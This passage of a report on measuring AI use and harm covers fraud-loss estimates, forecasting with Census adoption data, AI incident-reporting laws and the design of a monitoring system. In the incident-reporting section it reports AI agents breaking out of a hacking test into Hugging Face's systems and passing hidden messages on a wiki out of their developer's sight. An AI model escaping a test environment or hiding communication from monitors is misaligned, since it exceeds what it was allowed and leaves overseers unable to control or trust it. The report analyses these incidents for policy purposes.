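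A natural experiment could give a closer estimate of the money lost because of AI. If voice-cloning software began to work well in one language a year before it did in another, researchers could compare bank-recorded losses from calls by fake relatives in the two language groups over that year. If losses rose by 60 per cent in the first group and 40 per cent in the second, the software would have raised losses in the first group by about 14 per cent (1.6 divided by 1.4).

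This assumes that losses in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate and that gangs didn't switch from one language to the other. If they did, the comparison would count some displaced fraud as new fraud. Bank records would be more reliable than complaints, because news stories about cloned voices could make victims in the first group more likely to complain.

Police could also let researchers study the message logs and accounts they seize from fraud operations. The records would show what each gang earned before and after it adopted AI, how many people it contacted and how many staff it employed. Researchers could then compare these gangs with gangs that hadn't yet adopted AI over the same months. The sample would include only gangs the police had caught, but it could test the 4.5-times claim much better than a comparison of averages.

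## Combining sources into an estimate or a forecast

None of the five kinds of evidence gives a complete figure for AI use or misuse, so an analyst usually has to combine several. The work takes six steps:

1. Fix the quantity, the population and the period. "The cost of AI fraud" could mean many things, but "money that people and businesses in the United States lost in 2025 to fraud in which the offender used AI" is specific enough to estimate.
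2. List the sources, including any that measure only part of the quantity, such as a survey of how many victims report.
3. Trace each figure to whoever first counted it, so that one source doesn't count twice.
4. Put the figures on a common definition. INTERPOL's 55 per cent would drop out here, because a share of countries can't be turned into a share of crimes.
5. Correct the known errors, such as losses that victims never report.
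6. State a range, and name the assumption that does most to determine its width.

Tracing figures to their source takes patience because one survey can appear under many names. TechInformed, for example, reported that American firms had become better at predicting their own use of AI. Its article was based on *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, in which Highfill and Samuels, two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), compared firms' plans with what the firms later did. The BEA also published a summary of the study, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. All three documents take their adoption rates from the Census Bureau's business survey, as does much other writing on American firms. An analyst who averaged their rates would count the Census survey three times.

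Converting figures to a common definition can introduce a new error. When the St. Louis Fed economists made a conversion from European data, the result was at least twice the American rate that the broader Census question found. If nobody has tested a conversion, it is safer to give both figures with their definitions.

The table compares the five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it counts | Likely error | Delay | Who controls the data | Best use |
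| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews and official questionnaires | Opinions and experience of chosen people | Either way | Months | Researchers, police bodies | Finding new kinds of use and misuse |
| Firm and worker surveys | Answers from a sample | Low if the question is narrow, high if keen users are likelier to reply | Weeks to a year | Statistical agencies, research teams | Adoption rates and trends |
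| Usage data | Conversations, accounts, payments | High for adoption, low for misuse | Weeks to months | AI and payment companies | Intensity and timing of use |
| Incident databases | Events in published reports | Low | Days to years | Editors, the OECD | Showing that a harm occurs |
| Crime and fraud records | Complaints and losses | Low | Months to a year or more | Police, regulators, banks | Money lost in known cases |

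### A range for AI-assisted fraud losses

To estimate losses, an analyst can start from the recorded total and reverse the steps that lead from an event to a statistic:

true losses = recorded losses × (1 − share wrongly attributed to AI) / (chance that AI is recognised × share of losses reported)

The recorded figure is the $893 million in losses that the FBI labelled as AI-related in 2025. The other inputs below are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for AI-assisted fraud, but the two reporting shares, 50 and 14 per cent, are realistic for fraud in general. The first is close to the 45 per cent of losses that American victims reported to the police in the 2017 survey, and the second is close to the share that Australia's complaint service captures.

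| | Low estimate | High estimate | Effect on the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly attributed to AI | 10 per cent | None | 1.1 times |
| AI recognised | 80 per cent | 20 per cent | 4 times |
| Losses reported | 50 per cent | 14 per cent | 3.6 times |
| True losses | $2 billion | $32 billion | 16 times |

The low estimate is 0.893 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.5), and the high one is 0.893 / (0.2 × 0.14). Recognition affects the width of the range most, and wrong attribution has little effect.

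Researchers could measure recognition by taking frauds in which seized messages or accounts prove that the offender used AI, and checking what share of the victims' complaints mentioned it, giving more weight to larger losses. If that share was 40 per cent, the range would shrink to between $4 billion and $16 billion. But with a random sample of 200 complaints, and ignoring the weighting, the true share could be anywhere from 33 to 47 per cent, which would widen the range to between $3.4 billion and $19 billion.

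Interviewing another 30 investigators would probably leave the range at $2 billion to $32 billion. They might describe new scams or explain why victims miss the signs of AI, but they couldn't say what share of victims miss them.

Measuring the share of losses reported would help almost as much as measuring recognition. If 30 per cent of losses were reported, for instance, the range would be $3.3 billion to $15 billion. But recognition matters far more for estimating how much of all internet crime involves AI. If victims of AI-assisted fraud report as often as other victims, the reporting rate cancels out, and the FBI's figure of 4.3 per cent of losses implies a true share of between 5 and 21 per cent. If recognition were known to be 40 per cent, the true share would be about 10 or 11 per cent.

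The full range is also wider than it needs to be, because each end requires all three assumptions to be at their limits at once. Suppose that recognition is as likely to be between 20 and 40 per cent as between 40 and 80, and that the reporting share varies in the same way. If the two are independent, the result has a 90 per cent chance of falling between about $3 billion and $20 billion. But a public that knew more about fraud might be better at both recognising AI and reporting losses, which would make the extremes more likely.

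### Firms' plans as forecasts

A forecast usually starts from a recent figure, so any error in that figure carries over into the forecast. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments in 2025. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual revenue reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the old figure gives $14 billion and tripling the newer one gives $19 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains part of the miss. Most of the rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year.

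The Census survey helps forecasters of business adoption because it asks firms both whether they use AI now and whether they expect to use it during the next six months. The table compares some of those expectations with later results. The first two rows use the old wording about producing goods or services, and the last two use the broader wording from November 2025.

| When asked | Using AI then | Expecting to use it | Later rate |
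| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | 5.4 per cent | 6.6 per cent | About 5.7 per cent, September 2024 |
| Early 2025 | About 7 per cent | About 9 per cent | About 9 per cent, June 2025 |
| Late 2025 | About 18 per cent | Just over 20 per cent | Just over 21 per cent, spring 2026 |
| Early May 2026 | 19.8 per cent | At most 23 per cent | 24.6 per cent, early October 2026 |

*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) provides the figures for February 2024, and the growth that Allen reports implies the later rate in that row. Only about a quarter of the expected rise had happened by September.

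Highfill and Samuels found the same early optimism. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. Adoption then briefly rose faster than expected and has more recently been close to expectations, a pattern the economists call a learning curve.

On average, firms' expectations came within 2 percentage points of later use, but when only 5.4 per cent of firms use AI, a forecast of no change can be just as accurate. In the first row of the table, that forecast would have been off by 0.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the firms' plans. The plans were more accurate in the other three rows, so they do contain useful information.

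The last row casts some doubt on the learning curve. The U.S. Census Bureau reported that 20 to 23 per cent of businesses expected to use AI, depending on the survey, and adoption passed 23 per cent within about five months. Perhaps firms predict adoption well when it grows steadily but underestimate it when it speeds up. Highfill and Samuels want a longer series before they draw a firm conclusion.

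Accuracy also varied greatly between industries. In late 2025, firms in finance and professional services underestimated how much their use of AI would grow, although the national figure was nearly right. Someone forecasting for a single industry should therefore first check how accurate that industry's past forecasts were.

Plans to adopt AI are weaker evidence about its effects. Highfill and Samuels also compared the reasons firms gave for using AI between 2016 and 2018 with later production data for their industries. They found no statistically significant relative decline in labour's contribution to output growth in industries where more firms had wanted to automate workers' tasks. The data were too coarse to show whether individual firms had achieved what they wanted.

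### When a change of wording decides the answer

Suppose that in early October 2025 a forecasting site had asked whether the Census rate would pass 15 per cent by the end of the year. The rate was then about 10 per cent. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits what he calls an exploratory trend of 4.4 points a year to the old series. At that pace the rate would have reached about 11 per cent by the end of December, and 15 per cent only in late 2026. Firms' plans also suggested that the rate would stay below 15 per cent. The last figure for planned use under the old wording was about 14 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

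In November the Bureau broadened the question and the rate came out at 17.3 per cent, so the answer would have been yes. Forecasting sites often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who had studied the trend and given yes a 2 per cent chance would have scored 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1, while one who had guessed 60 per cent would have scored 0.16.

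Careful forecasters had little warning, because a Census Bureau filing available by August 2025 described upcoming extra questions about AI but said that the core questions were unchanged.

Yes may even have been the right answer. The new wording gave about 1.7 times the old rate. If that ratio had held all year, the share of firms using AI for any purpose would have passed 15 per cent around the middle of 2025, before anyone asked the question. The share using it to produce goods or services stayed well below that level. Whoever wrote the question would have had to say which share it was about.

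The same change makes it impossible to check the last plans that firms reported under the old wording. Under that wording, 14 per cent expected to use AI, and roughly 20 per cent did by spring. Much of the difference came from the new question, so comparing the two figures would exaggerate how far firms had underestimated their own use. Poleg's *Firms using AI* avoids this mistake by charting the two wordings as separate series with a visible break.

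Real forecast questions have failed in similar ways. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecaster gave a 40 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its risk framework, so the question had no answer. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile. The launch happened, but the market resolved as no because its rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it.

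A forecasting question can prevent such a dispute by specifying which version of the data counts. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the difference in the artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption* asked forecasters how far OpenAI would lead Anthropic among Ramp's business customers in April 2026, using the data "as first reported". Ramp's first figures showed Anthropic ahead, but its revised method implied that OpenAI had still been slightly ahead that month. Both sides could have claimed to be right if the question hadn't specified the first figures, though these may have been less accurate.

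### Rules for forecast questions

These rules draw on the examples above, on Gil and on Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from a large forecasting site:

- Decide whether the question is about a published figure or about the world. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* assumes that a question is about the "true answer" unless its author stresses otherwise.
- Quote the survey question word for word, and name the population, the period and the weighting.
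- Say what happens if the source changes its wording, definition or method.
- Say whether the first published figure or a revised one counts, and on what date someone will check it.
- Name a fallback source in case the first stops publishing, as the Census survey briefly did in autumn 2025.
- Use an average of several surveys if single results jump around.
- Ask about the same development through a second source, and ask separately how likely the first source is to change. Gil suggests both, but warns that too many questions spread forecasters' attention thinly.

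Under these rules, the 15 per cent question would be whether the share of firms using AI "in producing goods or services" would average more than 15 per cent across the last four Census estimates for 2025, as first published. It would also need a clause about changes to the survey's wording. Cancelling the forecast question after a change is fair, but it wastes the forecasters' work and may put them off the next question. Another option is to use the last four estimates under the old wording. That would have given the answer no, but it makes no more likely in general, because an early change leaves adoption less time to grow.

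### When agreement between sources is evidence

Forecasters and analysts often become more confident when several sources agree, but they should gain less confidence if the sources could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose that police interviews, a news database and fraud complaints all show a rise in AI-assisted fraud, and that each would show a rise 90 per cent of the time if such fraud was growing and 30 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Each source then triples the odds that it is growing. If the sources' errors are independent, an analyst who started at even odds should now be about 96 per cent confident. But if publicity about cloned voices drives all three, they will rise together whether or not fraud does. The three together are then no stronger evidence than one, and the analyst should be only 75 per cent confident.

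Adding more sources of the same kind doesn't remove a shared bias. If ten surveys each have a typical random error of 4 points, averaging them cuts that error to about 1.3 points. If all ten also overstate adoption by 10 points, the average will still be about 10 points too high.

According to the St. Louis Fed, several early papers concluded from the low adoption rates in Census data that AI was spreading slowly through American firms. Their agreement was weak evidence because they relied on the same narrow survey question.

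The evidence that AI use at work grew during 2025 is better. The Census rate rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, with no change in the question's wording. The share of workers who said they used generative AI for their jobs rose by 9.7 points in the year to November. The two surveys had different respondents, questions and samples, so a flaw in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Both increases could still be biased upward if firms and workers had become more willing to say that they use AI.

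Sources that tend to err in opposite directions can give a range for the true figure. For December 2025, the Census survey's adoption rate of 18 per cent is probably too low and the 46.6 per cent that Ramp found among its customers is probably too high, so the true rate was probably between the two. The upper limit is less certain because Ramp's records miss firms that use only free tools.

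## Collecting incident reports by law or in confidence

Much of the evidence on AI harm exists only because a company, victim or journalist chose to supply it. A government can require companies to report incidents, or offer confidentiality and some legal protection to people who report voluntarily. The European Union and several American states have passed laws that require reports of AI incidents, but these laws cover few incidents so far, and no one has yet published a total from them.

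### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires two groups of providers to report incidents. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Article 55 covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. In the United States, the main incident-reporting law in force is California's SB 53.

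| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | A "serious incident", with an unclear threshold | A "critical safety incident", mostly involving death or injury |
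| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest cases | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Who receives reports | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services |
| Start | Probably December 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Published totals | None so far | None so far | Yearly and anonymised, from 2027 |

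Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The amendment didn't postpone Article 73, but no system is legally high-risk until the definition applies, so the reporting duty probably applies to nobody yet.

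Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Reports will therefore probably increase for years as newer systems replace exempt ones, even if AI doesn't become more harmful. Article 73 also won't cover most misuse, because the tools involved, such as a voice-cloning app used by a fraudster, aren't normally high-risk systems.

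Most of these reports will go to national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will receive reports about systems built into very large online platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model.

Article 55 is already enforceable. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act doesn't specify how many days companies have to report an incident, but a code of practice that OpenAI has signed allows five for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

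News coverage shows some of what companies have reported. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test of their hacking skills and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about it. OpenAI also filed a report after outside researchers found that its agents had passed messages to one another on a dormant German wiki for two months. But the Commission told reporters that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

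*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. This suggests that the Commission did not trust the reports to give a complete count.

### What California counts

SB 53 covers any developer whose model passes a threshold of computing power, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident:

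- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a fourth kind of incident, which doesn't require harm. It occurs when a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to bring it out doesn't count.

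They argue that the Hugging Face breach may not qualify. It injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. But the models may have used every available means to finish their task without trying to hide anything, and the breach doesn't clearly show a greater risk of mass injury or damage.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the breach (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI opposed the law but has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

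California must begin publishing anonymised yearly reports by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The first total could well be zero, but that would be weak evidence that frontier models had caused no serious trouble, since even the Hugging Face breach may not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's SB 53. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. A developer may eventually have to report the same incident to all three states. If the states publish only anonymised totals, readers won't know whether three reports concern three incidents or one.

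Since August 2023, China has required AI providers to give users a way to report problems, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Providers must also tell the government about illegal content. Those reports wouldn't measure harm either, because content can be illegal without hurting anyone.

### Seven design choices

In that study, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim describe reporting systems in terms of seven choices, which they apply to nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table uses the same choices to compare SB 53 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots and other aviation staff.

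| Choice | SB 53 | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy goal | Government oversight | Learning from mistakes |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers and the public, to an emergency agency | Aviation staff, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety and some security | Safety |
| Harm or near miss | Mostly serious harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
| Compulsion | Compulsory for developers | Voluntary |
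| Anonymity | The state knows the developer, but published totals are anonymised | NASA removes names |
| What follows | Yearly totals, and fines for developers that don't comply | Safety warnings, with limits on using reports to punish people |

The goal of a reporting system affects most of its other design choices. The goal can be to help an industry learn from incidents or to hold companies responsible for harm. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because people who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer information. This is why the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to run the confidential system.

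Collecting reports from several groups makes a count more complete. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA receives reports of 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7 per cent.

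People rarely take complaints about products to the government. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and a government agency 10 per cent. A law that requires reports only from model developers could therefore miss complaints that users make to the companies whose apps run on those models.

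Near misses are much more common than serious harm, so they offer more to learn from. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. But an analyst can't use near misses to estimate harm without knowing the ratio of one to the other, which varies widely. The hospital study implies fewer than five harmless incidents for each harmful one, while another estimate is as high as 300.

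Companies can also exploit the wording of a reporting law. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification rules, and companies failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. That suggests compulsory reporting can make companies more careful, so a reporting rule may change the amount of harm it is used to measure.

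### Aviation: many reports but no rate

The Aviation Safety Reporting System received more than two million reports in its first 48 years, or about 40,000 a year. The reports have revealed hazards that no other source had captured. People submit them in large part because the FAA generally can't use them to punish the sender.

American accident rates are calculated by dividing compulsory accident reports by flights or hours flown. The FAA records the number of flights, but dividing voluntary reports by that number doesn't give a rate of dangerous events, because the result also depends on how willing pilots are to report. Two people on the same flight can also report the same event.

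Nobody knows what share of all near misses this system receives, and the 91 per cent estimate for wildlife collisions doesn't apply to it. Its success has been hard to copy. American railways have a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022.

### Automated vehicles: compulsory reports without mileage

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order covered crashes in which the system had been on within 30 seconds before impact. The first published data, for roughly ten months to May 2022, contained 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving.

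Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes, but its system wasn't necessarily the most dangerous. Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they could send crash data to the company automatically. A manufacturer that learned of crashes only from customers would miss more of them. The order also didn't require companies to report how far their vehicles had driven, so researchers couldn't calculate crash rates from the data alone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate a rate for its cars.

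Even compulsory reports can leave out important facts. In 2024 Cruise, another driverless taxi company, agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its reports on one crash omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

### Medicines: a separate source for the denominator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives about two million reports a year of adverse events, meaning harm that follows the use of a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. Manufacturers must report serious cases they learn about, but reporting is voluntary for patients and most doctors.

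Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to such systems. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from several countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent, with the middle half of the studies ranging from 82 to 98 per cent. If a regulator had 60 reports of a reaction, the median would imply 1,000 cases, and the middle half of the studies would imply between about 330 and 3,000.

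Analysts can partly avoid this problem by comparing shares of reports. If liver damage appears in 5 per cent of the reports about one medicine and 1 per cent of those about all others, the medicine deserves investigation. Analysts can make this comparison without knowing how many patients took each medicine, but it can mislead if publicity about liver damage makes patients and doctors more likely to report it.

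The FDA also has a system called Sentinel, which uses insurance claims and other health records. These records cover people who took a medicine without any problem, so researchers can calculate how often harm follows its use. Reports of harm alone can't provide that rate, however many people send them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People use the same chatbot for homework, legal advice and company, whereas a medicine has an approved use and a standard dose. Dividing the number of harmful conversations by all conversations would therefore mix very different risks. Suppose a provider has 1 billion conversations, of which 1 million concern mental health, and 100 of those, and no others, lead to harm. The rate is 1 in 10 million for all conversations but 1 in 10,000 for those about mental health. If mental health conversations doubled and other use stayed the same, the overall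 rate would roughly double, even though the chatbot had become no more dangerous.

Many people harmed by AI never used it. A patient usually knows which medicine they took, but someone who finds a fake nude image of themselves may not know which app made it. Pesticides are a closer comparison than medicines, because they can harm farm workers and consumers who didn't choose them. Wei and Heim describe a large network of organisations and professionals, including poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals, that collects and shares data on pesticide harms.

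Deliberate misuse is harder still to fit into these systems. A pilot may report an honest mistake in return for protection, but a fraudster has no reason to report a fraud, and no government should offer immunity for one. Those who could report it usually have only part of the information. An AI provider may know that an account wrote scam messages, as the companies' voluntary threat reports show, but the provider doesn't know who lost money, and the victim can't identify the account. Compulsory reports from providers would therefore reveal more attempted fraud but not the losses, unless investigators could match the reports with victims' complaints.

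### Arguments over compulsion

Compulsory reporting could bring officials more trivial reports than they can use, and Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can overwhelm a system. This is a serious problem for an agency that must respond to every report, but less so for one that wants to measure how common different incidents are. A random sample of 1,000 from 100,000 minor reports would give the share of each type to within about three percentage points.

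A high threshold also has a drawback, as the Hugging Face breach shows. Arnold and Llerena argue that states can use a wider definition because their reports require so little, and they would keep narrow definitions for more demanding reports. SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

Companies also worry about lawsuits. McGregor, the AI Incident Database's founder, points to a March 2026 jury verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar cases pending. The European Commission doesn't consider filing a report an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but a plaintiff may still be able to use the facts in it.

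Stronger legal protection would encourage fuller reports, but it could also deny victims evidence they need. A law could protect the report while leaving the company's original records available to courts. Legal risk is also part of the case for mandatory reporting, because a company that voluntarily discloses an incident attracts more scrutiny than a rival that keeps quiet. A legal duty would at least apply to both.

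Incident reports can contain trade secrets or details that would help attackers. Arnold and Llerena recommend clear confidentiality rules and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Doing so would protect companies but make the figures harder to check, because researchers can't remove duplicates or trace a trend to its cause from a yearly total alone.

The reporting burden on small firms depends on the law. SB 53's computing-power threshold excludes nearly all of them, but a provider of a high-risk system in Europe can be a small company. The EU's July amendment simplified paperwork for more of the smaller firms but left Article 73's reporting rules unchanged. A law can reduce the burden by letting firms send a short notice first and a full account later, as Article 73 does.

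A harder problem is that companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. SB 53's deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have less to report. OpenAI's own monitoring didn't catch its agents' use of the German wiki. If a regulator treats many reports as a sign of poor safety, companies have even less reason to look for incidents.

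Voluntary reporting alone probably wouldn't work for AI. Wei and Heim note that some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry, and that competition makes developers reluctant to share technical information. Uptake of voluntary reporting has also been low on American railways. The case is stronger for requiring reports of severe incidents, with a separate confidential channel for near misses and for reports from employees, users and outside researchers.

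### Beginning with security incidents

McGregor suggests that governments start by collecting reports of AI security incidents and add other kinds of harm later. Security agencies already collect and share reports of software flaws, and companies generally accept that this benefits them too. But companies have more reason to oppose a government record of harm to consumers, because it could increase their legal liability. McGregor sees H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, as a possible route. It would define terms such as "safety incident" and "security incident" and seek to establish a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports.

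The proposal is politically realistic, and a well-designed system could have recorded the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to prove deception or catastrophic risk. But most of the harms in the AI Incident Database, such as deepfake fraud or a false alarm at a school, aren't attacks on computer systems, so a count of security incidents could rise sharply while these harms fell, or the reverse. McGregor wants governments to label the figures as AI security data, which would make them harder to mistake for a measure of AI harm in general.

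A reporting system that starts with security could be difficult to expand to other harms later, because security agencies often keep a flaw secret until someone can fix it, while safety systems depend on sharing what went wrong. Wei and Heim also point out that a model's harmful behaviour can be probabilistic and harder to remove than a software flaw, which may have a patch. The government would therefore need different rules for publishing reports before it could use the same system for other harms.

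## Designing a monitoring system

Reporting laws cover only part of the harm AI causes, and they don't measure ordinary use at all. A government that wants to measure both could build a monitoring system from the six parts below. The staff numbers are rough assumptions that a statistics office should be able to correct using its own costs.

| Part | Error it removes | Cost or requirement | Who could run it |
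| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published definitions, with a rule for changes | False trends caused by new wording | Two or three staff, and six months of overlap at each change | Statistics office |
| Firm and worker surveys | Adoption rates that hide how much people use AI | Extra questions in existing surveys, and follow-up of firms that don't reply | Statistics office |
| AI module in crime victim surveys | Frauds that victims never report | A few questions for fraud victims, but at least 19,100 interviews to find them | Statistics office or justice ministry |
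| AI field in complaint forms, with a forensic sample | AI that victims miss or wrongly suspect | A new form, and about 18 examiners for 2,000 cases | Police collect complaints, statistics office draws the sample |
| Access to AI providers' usage data | Selective publication and missing denominators | A legal duty or contracts, and a secure computer system | Statistics office |
| Archive of every figure's origin | Double counting and misquotation | Two staff and a public website | Statistics office or national library |

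### Definitions and a rule for changing them

Countries have compared their survey questions about AI for years but have not agreed on a common set. The OECD's *AI measurement in ICT usage surveys* (2021) set out official definitions from Eurostat and seven countries. An expert group at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, compared nine household surveys in its *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence through household surveys* (2025). Some asked about AI use in the past month, others about the past three months or the past year, and only two asked how often people used it.

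The group defined AI as "technologies that imitate logical reasoning, learning, planning and creativity", but advises survey designers to keep this wording out of their questions because people find it easier to say whether they have used a chatbot to get information. It also recommends asking only about conscious use, since people can't report AI that they don't know is in their software. A monitoring system could adopt both ideas, as long as its published definition states that the count leaves out embedded AI.

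When a survey question changes, a random half of respondents would keep the old version for six months while the others get the new one. Even with the sample split, the Census Bureau's roughly 20,000 replies a round would have been enough to measure the effect of its 2025 change to within about one percentage point in a single round, before allowing for weighting. Six months would give enough replies to measure the effect in each large industry.

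Crime surveys need the same rule. According to ONS's *Improving crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026), estimates of anti-social behaviour rose partly because the questions changed in April 2025, an effect the office identified only afterwards. Running the old and new questions together for a period would have shown this at once. The rule should be in law, because a government can otherwise impose new wording overnight, as the US executive order on "Super Intelligence" did.

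### Asking how much people use AI

American business surveys are either quick or detailed. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, explains that the Annual Business Survey covers at least 300,000 businesses, but it includes AI questions only in some years and its results appear about two years late. The Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey is much faster, but the bureau has to withhold about 28 per cent of the state-level figures to protect confidentiality. The monthly household survey that tracks unemployment has no AI questions. Goldschlag proposes yearly AI questions in both business surveys and an AI supplement to the household survey.

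Questions on intensity should go to whoever is likely to know the answer. A large firm knows what it spends on AI but often not how many of its staff use it, while workers know what they did last week. Firms could report their spending, and workers could report how many days they used AI, roughly what share of their working time they used it for, and whether their employer provided it. If the office drew some of the workers from firms in the business survey, it could also find out which side is wrong when a firm and its workers give conflicting answers.

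Non-response can bias these surveys, and adding questions won't fix that. ONS got replies from 38,637 businesses in June 2026, a response rate of 26.7 per cent, and the American fortnightly survey's rate is even lower. Each year ONS could pursue a random sample of 1,000 non-responding firms by telephone and in person. If 700 eventually answered, it could estimate the adoption rate of such firms to within about three percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious bias.

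ONS is also working on an AI thematic account, a set of economic statistics that would bring together investment in AI, its production and its use, but wouldn't measure misuse. It published a methods paper, *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in the UK Economy using a thematic account*, in September 2026. ONS says in one place on its website that it hopes to develop the accounts by March 2027, but in another it commits only to recommending by then whether they are feasible and worthwhile, which is the safer expectation.

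### How many people a victim survey needs

The Bureau of Justice Statistics (2026), the US Justice Department's statistics agency, has tested new cybercrime questions and recommends adding some to three supplements of the national victim survey, including the one on fraud. The supplements could also include questions about AI. Questions about what a victim could observe, such as whether a caller sounded like a particular relative, should come first, because news coverage of deepfakes probably affects those answers less than it affects answers about AI.

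Some surveys already ask about AI-enabled crime, but questions about worry don't measure how many people have been victims. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Perceived risk of victimisation by AI enabled crimes* (2026) reports that half of respondents to the Australian Cybercrime Survey were worried about AI harming them or about becoming a victim of AI-enabled crime, and nearly one in five expected this to happen within a year.

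The questions themselves are cheap, because only fraud victims need to answer them. Finding enough victims is expensive. Suppose 0.5 per cent of adults fall victim to AI-assisted fraud each year, and the office wants to be 95 per cent confident that its estimate is within 0.1 percentage points. With a simple random sample, the number of respondents it needs is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a rate p of 0.005 and a margin of error d of 0.001, the required sample is 1.96² × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.001², or about 19,100 people. About 96 of them would be victims, which is too few for a reliable estimate of losses.

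Most national surveys need more people than this because interviewers often visit clusters of nearby homes, whose residents tend to face similar risks, and because weighting adds uncertainty. The design effect is the factor by which the required sample grows. The last column of the table assumes a design effect of 1.5.

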